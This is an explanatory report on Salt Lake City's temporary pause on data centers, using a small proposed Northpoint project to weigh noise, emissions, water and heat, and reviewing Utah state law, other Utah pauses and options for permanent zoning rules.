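Annual totals can obscure short-term pollution next to the building. If all 5 MW of the older engines ran together, they would emit about 89 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. The Iowa Department of Natural Resources' *Data Center Modeling Guidance* describes the long-term effect of such engines as relatively small but warns that running several at once could exceed short-term air limits. An outage during a winter inversion would be worst for Northpoint because the trapped air would hold the exhaust near the ground.

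Operators can reduce the risk from testing by running one engine at a time. Trinity Consultants' *UDAQ Clarifies When Emergency Engine Projects May Avoid 1-hour NO2 Modeling* (2026) reports that some smaller facilities can skip modeling for nitrogen dioxide if they test engines separately and only during the day. They must also meet standards for engine type, exhaust stacks and distance from the property line. These restrictions would not help during an outage, when a data center would need to run most of its engines at once.

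Cleaner engines would help in a long outage, and Illinois began requiring them for many new data center generators in January 2026. They help less in short tests, because the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides has to warm up first. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality recommends that data centers consider cleaner backup power but warns that short tests may not show the full benefit.

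Exhaust that meets the legal limits may still be harmful. Dr. David Moench argued in KSL's *Experts worry state regulations won't do enough to protect public* that current standards protect people too little. He was discussing the huge project proposed in Box Elder County, but his argument also applies to people living beside a smaller set of diesel engines.

### Why gas-powered campuses are different

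Much of the alarm in Utah is about data centers that would generate their own electricity. Their engines or turbines run all year, while Qlevr's would normally run only for tests and outages.

In Millard County, Joule Capital Partners plans more than 400 gas engines for a 4,000-acre data center. Oil & Gas Watch's *Company seeks permits for six gas power plants to run data center* (2026) puts their potential emissions at more than 4,100 tons of health-harming pollutants a year. The Northpoint generators would emit a few tons of nitrogen oxides in most years, even with older engines.

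Large groups of backup generators can also be a significant source of air pollution. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Technical Support Document for General Order 25AQ-GO-04*, a draft permit document for data centers, lists potential emissions of 367 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At the higher rate in the table, about 83 MW of engines would emit that much in 500 hours.

A data center near Reno is a closer comparison for Northpoint. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Director's Review and Preliminary Determination of Permit Issuance* (December 2025) proposed to approve the site's five emergency generators as a minor source. Together they can produce about 17.5 MW, more than three times what a 5 MW building would need.

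### Noise from cooling and generators

Cooling equipment is likely to bother neighbors more often than the generators, because it runs day and night. Closed-loop cooling may make the problem worse, because a design that saves water can need more or faster fans.

Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, if nothing blocks it. A 10-decibel increase sounds roughly twice as loud. The next table shows how quickly noise would fade from two starting levels, which are assumed, not measured from Qlevr's equipment. The first distance, 65 feet, is the minimum that the Northpoint plan sets between new buildings and existing homes.

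| Distance | Cooling equipment | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| 65 feet | 65 decibels | 75 decibels |
| 130 feet | 59 decibels | 69 decibels |
| 260 feet | 53 decibels | 63 decibels |
| 520 feet | 47 decibels | 57 decibels |

The nighttime limit at Qlevr's Minnesota site is 50 decibels. In this example, the cooling equipment would need about 370 feet of open ground to meet that limit, or 65 feet with a barrier that removed 15 decibels. The generators would still reach 60 decibels behind the same barrier. Qlevr's promise of 45 decibels at the Minnesota property line is therefore hard to keep, even with the sound wall it planned.

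Northpoint already gets noise from the airport directly to the south, but a cooling system can hum all night without the breaks that come between aircraft. Standard decibel readings also give little weight to low-pitched sound, which travels through walls more easily than high-pitched sound.

Local noise limits would apply to the data center even if the pause didn't. Qlevr has published no sound study for Northpoint, so residents can't tell whether the building would meet those limits.

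### Light, heat and construction

Data centers often keep security lights on all night. The effect on neighbors depends on the height, brightness and direction of the lamps, and shields can keep most of the light on the property. Northpoint's M-1A district requires dark-sky lighting, but Qlevr's site is in the older BP district. A warehouse with trucks arriving at night could need as much light.

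A 5 MW data center would release about as much heat as strong midday sun delivers to 1.2 acres. People close to the radiators might notice warm air, but a building this size is unlikely to change the neighborhood's temperature. The average data center under construction in Utah, at 370 MW, would release as much heat as midday sun on more than 90 acres, day and night. A campus with its own gas engines would also release their waste heat.

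Construction would bring dust, noise and heavy vehicles for a year or more if the schedule is similar to the one in Indiana. Utah has dust rules for areas that violate or have violated particle standards, including Salt Lake City. The building may be fairly small, since Qlevr's other projects are about 55,000 square feet, less than half the size of the smallest warehouse planned on the Scannell campus.

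### A data center or another warehouse

If the city keeps a data center off the site, a warehouse will probably go there instead, and residents may not welcome that either. KSL reports that they had pleaded with the city to help stop the largest warehouses. A data center would need few deliveries once it opened, and the one in Indiana would start with no more than 12 full-time workers.

A 126,000-square-foot warehouse on the site, the smallest on the Scannell plan, would bring 63 truck trips a day, assuming one trip for every 2,000 square feet. With a data center there instead, neighbors would avoid most of that traffic, along with the shaking and the danger to people walking or cycling.

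The data center might not pollute the air less than the warehouse. If each truck emitted 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile and drove 20 miles within the valley, the warehouse's trucks would emit about 2 tons a year, close to the total from 5 MW of older diesel generators running for 50 hours. But the trucks would spread their exhaust along miles of road, while the generators would release theirs at one site beside homes. With cleaner generators or fewer hours of testing, the data center would emit less across the valley than the warehouse's trucks.

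The noise would also be different. Trucks are loud when they pass, brake or back up, but a warehouse may be quiet at night if it closes, while a data center runs day and night. Someone living on 2200 West could easily be better off near a well-shielded data center than near a busy warehouse, but a data center with loud fans and no sound wall could be worse. Nighttime noise and exhaust during outages are the city's best evidence for stricter rules for data centers than for warehouses, but neither shows that every data center would harm its neighbors.

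### Birds near the lake

The Great Salt Lake's wetlands attract many migratory birds. Artificial light can draw birds off course at night and make them more likely to hit buildings, and constant noise can make it harder for them to hear each other. Birds would be less likely to hit a one-story data center with few windows than a tall glass building. No public study has estimated the effect of the Northpoint project on birds.

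Shielded lights and quieter fans would help both the birds and the residents, whose interests Petro put first, Semerad reported. But a location for the equipment that is better for one could be worse for the other. The nearest homes are to the north and across 2200 West to the east, so noisy equipment would disturb residents least in the southwest corner of the lot. That would put it closer to the wetlands west of Northpoint.

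## Other pauses in Utah and the state's power over them

At least seven other Utah cities and counties stopped considering new data centers before Salt Lake City did. Several were reacting to Stratos, an enormous project proposed in Box Elder County. That county's pause exempted Stratos, and the permanent rules that followed ban only large data centers, so a developer could still build one there the size of Qlevr's other projects. State lawmakers are drafting a bill for the session that starts in January. It would leave the decision about data centers to local governments, so the state looks more likely to add to Salt Lake City's rules than to override them.

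### The project that started the dispute

O'Leary Digital, co-founded by the celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary, wants to build a data center campus called Stratos in the Hansel Valley, near the northern tip of the Great Salt Lake. The campus could cover roughly 20,000 acres. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reports that Stratos's power plants could eventually generate up to 9 gigawatts, 1,800 times what a 5 MW data center needs, although the first phase would have only 1.5 gigawatts.

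The company's water application, filed on October 15, gives a somewhat smaller total. It describes 11 clusters of data center buildings, 7.5 gigawatts of gas power and 4,850 employees, according to KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center*. Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, expects the finished project to use less than 900,000 gallons of water a day. That figure is 4.5 times what Salt Lake City allows a single user. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who directs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, doubts that this would be enough. He said that if the project ran on gas engines, it would have to use water 10 to 100 times as efficiently as today's best plants, and that no gas turbine plant came close.

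Not long ago, Utah cities competed for data centers, and several wanted the one Meta built in Eagle Mountain, Clearfield Mayor Mark Shepherd told the Standard-Examiner. Public opinion changed when the Stratos plans came out in spring 2026. Over 70% of the more than 500 registered Box Elder County voters in one poll opposed the project, although an opposition group had helped circulate the poll. Two of the three county commissioners lost their Republican primaries in June, partly because of Stratos. The dispute also became an issue in state lawmakers' primaries, and Governor Spencer Cox issued an executive order with some guardrails, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers start drafting data center bills*.

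### How MIDA took over the land use power

The Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) is a state body that promotes economic development with a military element. In May 2026, the Box Elder County commissioners approved an agreement that gave MIDA control of land use in the Stratos area for 50 years. County zoning doesn't apply there during that time (*Kevin O’Leary-backed data center is still coming for this Utah county*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

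The county says its commissioners never approved the data center itself, FOX 13 News reported. That is literally true, but they gave up the county's main means of controlling it. Commissioner Lee Perry says they had little power to block the project anyway. The county had no rules for data centers, and large parts of its unincorporated land had no zoning.

Opponents wanted a public vote on the commissioners' decisions, but the county rejected two proposed referendums. Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz had supported a vote and called Stratos "ultimately a local decision" in FOX 13 News' *House Speaker Mike Schultz backs citizen referendum*. The group behind the referendums sued. The advocacy group Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents sued separately, accusing officials of violating residents' civil rights by not allowing a vote. Three lawsuits were pending in October.

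Palandjian told KSL in October that the project was "not on hold" and that design work and environmental studies were under way, but he gave no timetable. The Utah Division of Water Rights still has to decide on the water application, which environmental groups have challenged.

### The pauses before Salt Lake City's

The table lists the main pauses in order, with Salt Lake City's last.

| Place | Start of the pause | End of the pause | Permanent rules |
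|---|---|---|---|
| Iron County | May 2026 | November 2026 | Being drafted in September |
| Box Elder County | June 10 | About December 7 | Adopted December 2 |
| Logan | June 30 | About December 27 | Draft presented October 5 |
| Grand County | July 7 | January 3, 2027 | Two options being drafted in November |
| Clearfield | September 8 | About March 7, 2027 | City studying whether it needs them |
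| Salt Lake County | September | When the county adopts new rules | Expected in 2027 |
| Salt Lake City | November 17 | Mid-May 2027 | Staff told to draft them |

Iron County's pause covered new and incomplete applications for data centers, their power plants and large solar projects. By specifying incomplete applications, the county made it fairly clear that complete ones could continue. One earlier proposal, the Antelope Data Center, moved forward in June, after the pause began.

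Box Elder County passed a similar pause for its unincorporated land on June 10. The county stopped accepting building permit, zone change, land use and business license applications for data centers, but the pause could not apply to Stratos because MIDA controls it. At the meeting, resident Brigette Cottam asked why the commissioners had not acted earlier, "when there could have been a chance to save this place". Salt Lake City's pause may also have come too late for Northpoint if Qlevr's June application was complete.

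Logan's city council adopted its pause on June 30, according to Logan Municipal Council's *Summary of an Ordinance* (2026). The ordinance names no exempt project and bars the city from accepting, processing or approving applications. Read literally, that would include applications already on file, although vested rights might still protect complete ones. The pause also covers changes of use and data centers that are secondary to another use of a property, so it is more likely than Salt Lake City's to affect a hospital's server room.

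Cache County, which includes Logan, also adopted a pause by July 1. Stratos inspired the pause, according to *As data centers weigh on Utahns’ minds, another county has hit pause* (Marchant, 2026). Grand County followed on July 7.

Clearfield had no project to stop when it adopted its pause on September 8. Shepherd explained that the city's zoning didn't list data centers as an allowed use anywhere, so a developer would have needed a council decision even without a pause. The pause mainly gave the city time to study the subject. A pause made far more difference in Salt Lake City, where the zoning already allowed data centers.

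Shepherd said he was "totally in favor" of data centers if cities handled them properly. He also appears to have had a role in the Stratos decision, as KSL's *Data center backer says foes' wishes should be honored* identifies a Mark Shepherd as a member of the body that voted for the project. He thought that if the opponents' challenge went ahead, its result should stand.

### Salt Lake County's pause

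In September the Salt Lake County Council unanimously passed a resolution that mainly told staff to draft data center rules for unincorporated land, but the county also won't consider new data centers until it adopts those rules. This account comes from South Valley Ledger's *Salt Lake County's data center pause stops at Draper's city limits* (2026), an automated local news report. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake County hit pause on data centers* (2026) likewise describes a pause and instructions to study every legal option.

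A resolution is usually weaker than an ordinance. If the county passed nothing else, a landowner with a complete application for a use the zoning already allowed could argue that the county had to process it. So the county's measure may not have the same legal force as Salt Lake City's, although council member Chris Wharton called it a moratorium.

The county's measure could not cover Qlevr's site, because the site is inside Salt Lake City. The measure does cover a strip of unincorporated land northeast of the airport, which may be close to Northpoint. So for two months, the city's zoning may have allowed a data center on one side of the city boundary while the county would not consider one on the other.

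### What Box Elder County and Logan did next

Box Elder County adopted permanent rules on December 2, five days before its pause was due to end. The rules ban large data centers on unincorporated land. Smaller ones must use less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, stand on properly zoned land and follow new guidelines. Developers must also go through the planning commission before the county commissioners can approve a project, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

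On the same day, the commissioners zoned all the unzoned land, mostly for agriculture. This may matter as much as the ban, because the county had partly blamed gaps in the zoning for letting Stratos proceed. Stratos is still exempt. Perry, who leaves office in January, said he would have preferred such a law years ago.

Logan was still drafting its rules in October, when it held its second open house on them. The draft needed votes from the planning commission and the city council. Marchant's *Logan may welcome data centers* reports that the draft would allow data centers only in industrial park zones, on sites of up to 8 acres, and ban open-loop cooling. The next table compares the main limits with the estimates for Northpoint, which are based on Qlevr's other projects.

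| | Box Elder County | Logan's draft | Northpoint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Under 10 MW | Under 10 MW | Probably 3 to 5 MW |
| Water per day, averaged over a year | Under 8,900 gallons | Up to 27,000 gallons | Very little with closed-loop cooling, or about 57,000 gallons with evaporative cooling at 5 MW |
| Floor area | No limit reported | Up to 100,000 square feet | Perhaps 55,000 square feet |
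| Distance from homes | No minimum reported | At least 1,000 feet | Homes next to the lot |
| Approval | Planning commission, then county commissioners | Conditional use permit | Permitted use before the pause |

Box Elder County and Logan would both accept a data center of about this size if it used closed-loop cooling. If it used evaporative cooling that consumed 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, their water limits would restrict it to about 0.8 MW in the county and 2.4 MW in Logan. Salt Lake City's water cap is much looser and would allow 17.5 MW under the same assumption.

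Logan's distance rule would keep a data center of any size off Qlevr's lot. It would also greatly reduce noise, since cooling equipment that measured 65 decibels at 65 feet would measure about 41 decibels at 1,000 feet, even without a wall. But such a large buffer can rule out most of a city's industrial land, and some residents at the open house thought the draft was too strict.

Logan can also protect household electricity bills in a way Salt Lake City can't, because Logan owns its electric utility. The utility is working on a special rate to make data centers pay for the extra power they require.

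Neither Logan nor Grand County is completely banning data centers. Logan's council chair, Mike Johnson, said the city couldn't impose a complete ban but could write rules so strict that few developers would want to build. Grand County is paying an engineering firm up to $5,000 to draft rules for smaller data centers and, as far as state law allows, a ban, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah county is spending $5K to help it decide* (2026). Iron County chose to work on limits, and the Tribune's *A Utah county wants tighter limits on data centers* (2026) describes a draft with a water cap, noise and lighting restrictions, efficient cooling and more discretion for the county.

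### What state leaders are planning

Much of the debate at the state capitol is about MIDA. In August, Cox announced that he would push for legislation to reform it (Winslow, 2026, *Cox pushes MIDA reforms after data center blowup*). Lawmakers questioned the head of MIDA about Stratos in October. On November 9, Schultz said MIDA should not decide on new data centers, according to KSL's *A 'huge mistake'*. Three days later, he told FOX 13 News that bills regulating data centers would come in the next session.

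A working group of lawmakers presented its plans on November 18, the day after Salt Lake City's vote. Representative Paul Cutler, a Republican member, said local officials would "get to decide whether a data center is appropriate for their community". According to Banta (2026), in *Utahns don’t want data centers, but they are coming*, the planned bill would:

- require every data center proposal to go through a city or county, so that MIDA and the Utah Inland Port Authority could support a project but not originate one;
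- require local governments to have policies on zoning, setbacks, noise, heat, vibration and architecture before they approve a data center;
- reduce tax incentives and send some of the tax revenue to a state fund for environmental improvements, while most stayed local.

Lawmakers are not considering a statewide pause. KPCW's *Proposed bill could limit MIDA power in Utah* (2026) reports that the proposal is headed to the January session. Senator Chris Wilson, the next Senate majority leader, said it would "be a while" before a full draft was ready.

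Representative Doug Owens, a Democrat, has filed a separate bill that would require an environmental assessment for every proposed data center. FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmaker introduces bill to review data centers* mentions no minimum size, so the bill could add a review of water, air, light and wildlife for a small data center like the one in Northpoint. To pass it, Owens would need support from Republicans, who control the legislature.

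The tax changes would probably make little difference to Qlevr. The current sales tax exemption applies to data centers of at least 150,000 square feet, according to slides for a Utah Legislature committee, and Qlevr's other projects are about a third of that size. Cutler's presentation estimated that a 250 MW data center would produce between $25 million and nearly $70 million a year in taxes, depending on the condition of its equipment. At the same rate, a 5 MW center would produce about $500,000 to $1.4 million a year, and Salt Lake City would receive only part of it.

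### Whether the state could change the city's rules by May

Salt Lake City gets its zoning power from state law, so the legislature can limit it. Lawmakers could require cities to allow data centers in industrial districts, limit how strict local standards may be, or shorten temporary pauses. They overruled the city on land use in 2018, when they created the inland port authority and required the city to allow port-related uses in the authority's area. The city sued, but in 2022 the Utah Supreme Court upheld the zoning requirements.

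The working group's plan would not override the city this time. Cutler said lawmakers didn't want to impose state mandates, and both he and Schultz have argued for leaving decisions to local governments. Their views could change as the bill moves through the legislature, especially if data center companies object to local bans that vary from place to place.

Utah's regular legislative session lasts 45 days, and new laws normally take effect 60 days after it ends. A law passed in the 2027 session would therefore take effect in early May, less than two weeks before Salt Lake City's pause ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted for an earlier date. The city will know by March what the legislature has passed, but its own draft should be well advanced by then.

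The planned bill could strengthen the city's position if the pause ended before the new rules were ready. Data centers would become a permitted use again in the BP district, but the bill, if passed, might stop the city from approving one until it had the required policies. The council has already instructed staff to cover noise and heat, but they would also need to cover setbacks, vibration and architecture to be sure of meeting the proposed state requirements.

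This protection may not extend to small projects. *What counts as a large data center* (Banta, 2026) reported that lawmakers in August were considering defining a large data center as one of around 100 MW or more, and that Cutler said smaller ones "don't have the outsize impact" of larger ones. If the bill used that threshold, it would not cover a 5 MW building beside homes, and the city would have to deal with that through its own zoning.

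### MIDA, the inland port and the Northpoint site

Qlevr's site is almost certainly outside the areas where MIDA controls land use. The developer applied to Salt Lake City for a building permit, and the site has a city zoning designation. In a MIDA area, the developer would not normally need approval under the city's zoning, just as Stratos doesn't need Box Elder County's. Semerad doesn't mention MIDA or the port authority in connection with the project.

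The inland port is closer to Northpoint, with a project area in the city's northwest quadrant, but the pause would apply even if the site were inside that area. In *UIPA's Position on Data Centers*, published in June 2026, the Utah Inland Port Authority said that it doesn't zone property or approve land uses, and that it "supports and adheres to data center moratoriums enacted by local communities". It also said it was not recruiting data centers or giving them financial incentives.

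The authority's board could change this policy, because a policy statement doesn't bind it as a law would. The planned state bill would prevent the authority by law from originating a data center project, but it would not stop a private developer like Qlevr, which went to the city on its own.

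## Writing permanent rules before the pause ends

Salt Lake City has until about May 16, 2027, to replace the pause with permanent rules. It met its last deadline of this kind five days early, and data center rules will be harder to write. If the council is late, state law may protect the city for only a few more weeks. The council also has to decide how much control it wants over each project. Conditional use approval would give the council less control than residents might expect, and a size threshold could fail to cover buildings like the one Qlevr proposed.

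### The calendar to May 2027

State law requires the planning commission to hold a public hearing, which residents did not get for the pause, and make a recommendation before the council votes on permanent zoning rules. Salt Lake City Code *21A.50.040* adds other steps. A zoning amendment begins with a petition, and planners then write a staff report that covers comments from the public and other city departments. After the commission makes its recommendation, the administration sends the proposal to the council, which must hold a second public hearing within 90 days.

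The 200,000-gallon water cap is the best guide to how long it takes to write permanent rules, because its latest version also began as a 180-day rule. The table uses the water cap's dates from Salt Lake City and the Salt Lake City Council and applies the same intervals to the data center pause.

| Step | Water cap, 2026 | Data center rules at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Council adopts the temporary rule | March 24 | November 17, 2026 |
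| Mayor starts the permanent amendment | March 31 | November 24 |
| 45-day comment period begins | April 2 | November 26 |
| Comment period ends | May 17 | January 10, 2027 |
| Planning commission holds its hearing and votes | May 27 | January 20 |
| Staff brief the council | July 21 | March 16 |
| Council holds its hearing | August 18 | April 13 |
| Council votes | September 15 | May 11 |
| Temporary rule expires | September 20 | May 16 |

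The city may already be behind this pace. In late November, the Salt Lake City Council's *Meeting Recaps* (2026) listed nothing about data centers after the vote, and the city doesn't appear to have announced a petition, a draft or a hearing date since. Staff could still be working on an unpublished draft.

The water cap was also an easy case. Planners only had to change a few lines of an existing rule. They received one written comment, and nobody spoke at the commission's hearing. A staff report to the Salt Lake City Council listed August 25 as a possible date for the vote, but the council voted three weeks later and would have missed the deadline if it had taken another week.

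City staff have to define data centers as a land use and write standards on energy, water, noise, heat and light, probably with many more people commenting. The M-1A district took almost 14 months from the council's request to adoption in January 2025, according to the Salt Lake City Planning Division's *Adopted Zoning Amendments*. The city has also run past a 180-day limit before. According to the same page, the council adopted temporary zoning rules for public school properties on February 18, 2025, but didn't make them permanent until November 18, three months after the 180 days ran out.

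The council can save time on its own part of the schedule. It held its first briefing on the water cap 55 days after the commission's recommendation and took the final vote 56 days after that.

The council can also use its new power to vote without a recommendation once the planning commission has had "adequate time", which the Utah Code doesn't define in days. The council would have a strong case for going ahead if the commission received a draft in January and still hadn't voted in April, but a weak one if staff delivered the draft on May 1. Slow drafting is the more likely cause of delay, and this power wouldn't prevent it.

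The council doesn't have to follow the commission's advice. In Provo, Utah, the planning commission voted 5–0 in March 2026 to recommend against tighter data center rules, according to its *Report of Action* (2026), but the city council passed tighter rules 5–1 about a month later.

### If the rules are late

If the pause expires before the new rules take effect, the old zoning returns, and data centers become a permitted use in the business park district again. Even if the gap lasts only a few days, a developer could gain a vested right to the old rules by filing a complete application. The council also has to vote early enough for the city to publish the ordinance before the pause ends. The draft permanent water cap, for example, was to take effect on the day it was first published.

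The council can't count on renewing the pause, because Section 10-20-504 provides for renewal only in highway study areas. The section doesn't expressly forbid a second ordinance with new findings, so the council could try one. But a developer would have good reason to sue over it, because the 180-day limit would be meaningless if a city could pass the same pause every six months.

The city may get some extra time from the pending ordinance rule, which lets it hold new applications to a change it has formally begun. Logan's council discussed this when it adopted its own pause. Council member Jeannie Simmonds asked whether work on the permanent rules could continue after the 180 days. City attorney Craig Carlston said it could, as long as the proposal was actively moving through the process, and that applications filed after the process began might have to meet the proposed rules. Logan Municipal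 Council's *Special Meeting Minutes for June 30, 2026* (2026) record no discussion of the limits on this protection, but state law has two important ones:

- **A second 180-day limit.** Under Section 10-20-902(1)(b), once 180 days have passed since the city began the change, it must process an application without regard to the change if it hasn't enacted it. The section also limits a city's use of a pending change after a temporary regulation has blocked the application within the previous 12 months.
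- **No double use.** Under Section 10-20-504(2)(b), the city can't apply the pause to an application that the pending change already impairs or prohibits.

Suppose the mayor formally starts the amendment on December 15, 2026, so the second 180-day period ends on June 13, 2027. The pause expires on May 16 with the new rules unfinished, and a developer files a complete application for a business park site on May 20. The city can hold that application to the proposed rules for now. If the council adopts the rules on June 8, they apply to the application. If the vote is delayed until June 15, the developer is entitled to a decision under the old zoning.

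In this example, the pending ordinance rule gives the city 28 days after the pause, the same number of days it waited to start the amendment. Starting the amendment on March 1 would protect the city until August 28, but it would leave residents and the planning commission much less time before the pause ended. A developer could also argue that the city began the change on November 17, when the council told staff to write the rules. If a court agreed, the second period would end on the same day as the pause.

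The pause and the pending change might both block an application filed in January, so the city would have to decide which one to apply. Relying on the pending change would be safer if the city expected to finish the new rules on time, because a developer blocked by the pause might later cite the 12-month provision to avoid those rules.

### How much say the council would keep

The permanent rules probably won't apply to Qlevr if its June application was complete, so they matter most for later developers. The council's main choice is whether to refuse all data centers, approve any that meet written standards, or decide case by case.

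A full ban is the simplest rule to draft. The city could model it on a recent proposal to remove jails and community correctional facilities from its lists of allowed uses. Younger (2026) reports in *Text Amendment regarding Community Correctional Facilities and Jails* that the planning commission began that amendment on April 8, and the staff report was ready by July 8.

But deleting data centers from the lists may not be enough. The Utah Code requires every city to have a process for business uses that its ordinances don't mention. A developer can ask whether a data center fits an existing category and, if it doesn't, ask the council to add a new one. The council has to consider the request and explain any refusal in writing. The city would have a stronger legal position if it defined data centers and expressly prohibited them, as it does with land uses that exceed the water cap.

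A narrower rule could ban data centers in the business park district but still allow them in some manufacturing districts. That would protect the homes beside Northpoint's undeveloped business park land without banning data centers citywide. State law requires uniform rules for each kind of building throughout a zoning district, so the council couldn't ban data centers on Northpoint's business park land and allow them elsewhere in the same district. It could, however, create a separate district for one of the areas.

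Another option is an overlay, a set of extra zoning rules that the council adds to particular sites. Provo City Code's *Data Center Overlay Zone* limits the overlay to two industrial zones. A developer who wants to use it on a new site must request a rezone, which the council is free to refuse.

In February, the Provo City Planning Commission voted 5–2 to recommend a zoning overlay for a proposed data center, with an agreement that required closed-loop water and barred on-site primary power generation. The city council rejected the overlay anyway, according to KSL's *Provo City Council denies zoning change for proposed data center*. Opponents had raised concerns about noise, the environment and energy costs.

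An overlay also gives a city more room to negotiate. Under Section 10-20-508, a city can't require a development agreement for a permitted use, but it can when an applicant seeks a zone change. Salt Lake City could therefore ask for a sound wall, limits on generator testing or other commitments in return for the overlay. But developers could spend months designing a project that met every written standard and still lose the vote. That uncertainty might drive away small, quiet data centers as well as large ones.

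### Why conditional use is weaker than it sounds

A conditional use permit lets the city examine each project and require changes. But under Section 10-20-506, the city "shall approve" the use if reasonable conditions can mitigate its expected harms under the applicable standards, even if those conditions don't eliminate the harms.

Suppose the city sets a nighttime noise limit of 50 decibels at the property line, and a developer's cooling equipment would reach 60. The developer offers to install quieter fans and a wall, which would reduce the noise to 48 decibels. Neighbors could still hear the equipment and might all oppose the project, but the city could not refuse it because of the noise. It could do so only if reasonable conditions could not reduce the noise substantially enough to meet the standards.

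The standards also have to be objective and written into an ordinance. A noise limit or a minimum distance would be much easier to enforce than a rule that a data center must "fit the neighborhood." The decision on a proposed data center is administrative, so whoever makes it has to apply the standards, even if the council would have voted no.

This approach would still improve on the old business park zoning. The city could require a sound study and a public hearing, and residents could point out errors in the developer's evidence. But if the council promises public input and offers only a conditional use hearing, residents may end up like Qlevr's neighbors in Indiana and Minnesota, who spoke at length to officials with little power to say no.

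### Size thresholds

A size threshold can keep rules for giant data centers from affecting small ones. Provo's council adopted one in April by removing power generation as a permitted use. The city's power agency requires data centers over 50 MW to generate their own electricity on site, so the change effectively caps data centers at 50 MW (Nielson 2026, *Provo City Council approves amendment that will restrict large data centers*).

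That threshold is ten times the upper estimate for the Northpoint project. If Salt Lake City copied it and did nothing else, a 5 MW building could still go up next to homes. A very low threshold would cover such buildings, but it might also cover a large server room at a hospital or university.

The city also has to choose what to measure. Floor area is easy to check on a building plan, but electrical capacity is a better guide to the heat a data center releases and the backup power it needs. Qlevr's Indiana plan has 3 MW of capacity in 55,000 square feet. At the same density, a 350,000-square-foot building would use about 19 MW, but a developer could use far more electricity in the same space by installing more powerful equipment.

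Any threshold needs a rule for projects with several buildings. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a 50 MW limit by building two 45 MW data centers side by side. The water cap already avoids a similar problem by counting all the meters that serve one land use.

### Distance and noise

A small data center's distance from the nearest home matters more than its size. The next table compares four distances, based on the earlier assumption that cooling equipment measures 65 decibels and generators 75 decibels at 65 feet. The last column gives the area within each distance of a single home.

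| Minimum distance | Where the figure comes from | Cooling noise | Generator noise | Area ruled out by one home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 feet | Northpoint plan, for all new buildings | 65 decibels | 75 decibels | 0.3 acres |
| 200 feet | Provo's overlay | 55 decibels | 65 decibels | 3 acres |
| 1,000 feet | Logan's draft | 41 decibels | 51 decibels | 72 acres |
| Half a mile | Tucson, Arizona, for large data centers | 33 decibels | 43 decibels | 503 acres |

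Provo's 200-foot setback would not bring the noise in this example below a 50-decibel nighttime limit without quieter equipment or a wall. Logan's 1,000 feet would be enough for the cooling equipment and nearly enough for the generators. With a half-mile setback, one home could rule out more land than the entire 434-acre Scannell campus. Northpoint has a few dozen homes, so that rule would come close to banning data centers there.

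A shorter required distance combined with a strict noise limit would give developers more options, such as moving the building, buying quieter fans or building a wall. The city could require a sound study before it issued a permit and measurements after the data center opened, with separate limits for day and night. The rule would also need a separate limit for low-pitched hum.

### Water, energy and generators

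The city already requires closed-loop systems in M-1A and could extend that requirement to every district where it allows data centers. It should also set a strict annual water limit for data centers to keep closed-loop systems from relying on evaporative towers outside. Qlevr's Minnesota design could probably meet such a limit after the first fill.

Generators are harder for Salt Lake City to regulate because the state issues the air permits. But the Utah Code allows city land use rules to cover air quality. The city could require developers to put generators on the side of the building away from homes and run routine tests only during the day, one engine at a time. These rules would help with exhaust and noise, though less so during a power outage.

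### What cities outside Utah have done

Many other cities adopted pauses in 2026, and several gave themselves more time than Utah law allows.

| City | Length of the pause | Data centers covered | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | One year | Over 20 megavolt-amperes | 2027, with a possible six-month extension |
| Denver | One year | All new ones | May 2027 |
| Minneapolis | Six months | Over 350,000 square feet | Probably November or December 2026 |
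| Cleveland | Three months | Standalone ones, including expansions | October 16, 2026, with a possible three-month extension |
| Tulsa | About nine months | New ones, except two phases of one project | December 31, 2026, or when new zoning passes |
| Indianapolis | Almost 17 months | All new ones | End of 2027 |

Seattle adopted its pause after four companies approached the city's electric utility about five data centers. Together, the data centers could need 369 MW, about as much as one average data center now under construction in Utah. GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reports that the pause lasts one year. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* explains that it applies to data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW). Council member Eddie Lin wanted to keep smaller facilities that serve hospitals, universities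 and 911 calls. The council ordered studies of the grid, water, utility rates, jobs and public health.

Denver's one-year pause started in May and will end within days of Salt Lake City's 180-day pause. It has no reported size threshold. A task force is to help the city develop rules on energy, water, noise and location, according to *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026). The pause came too late to stop a building that CoreSite was constructing close to homes. Council president Amanda Sandoval apologized to the neighbors and called allowing the project "a misstep", Denver7 reported. But the pause blocked two more buildings planned for the same campus. Salt Lake City's pause could likewise stop later data centers in Northpoint even if Qlevr's goes ahead, unless an existing agreement protects them.

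The Minneapolis City Council voted 8–5 in May to pause data centers larger than 350,000 square feet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). A six-month pause starting with that vote would have ended in late November, but MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council committee votes for 6-month pause on new data centers* (2026) described a committee vote in June, so the pause may have started later. A building the size of Qlevr's other projects would be less than a sixth of the Minneapolis threshold and far below Seattle's.

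Cleveland's pause covered only data centers that are the main use of a site, not a company's server room inside a larger building. City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) notes that the city had no hyperscale data centers, the very large kind built for a single technology company. Salt Lake City could use the same distinction in its permanent rules to protect server rooms in hospitals and universities without exempting a small commercial data center beside homes.

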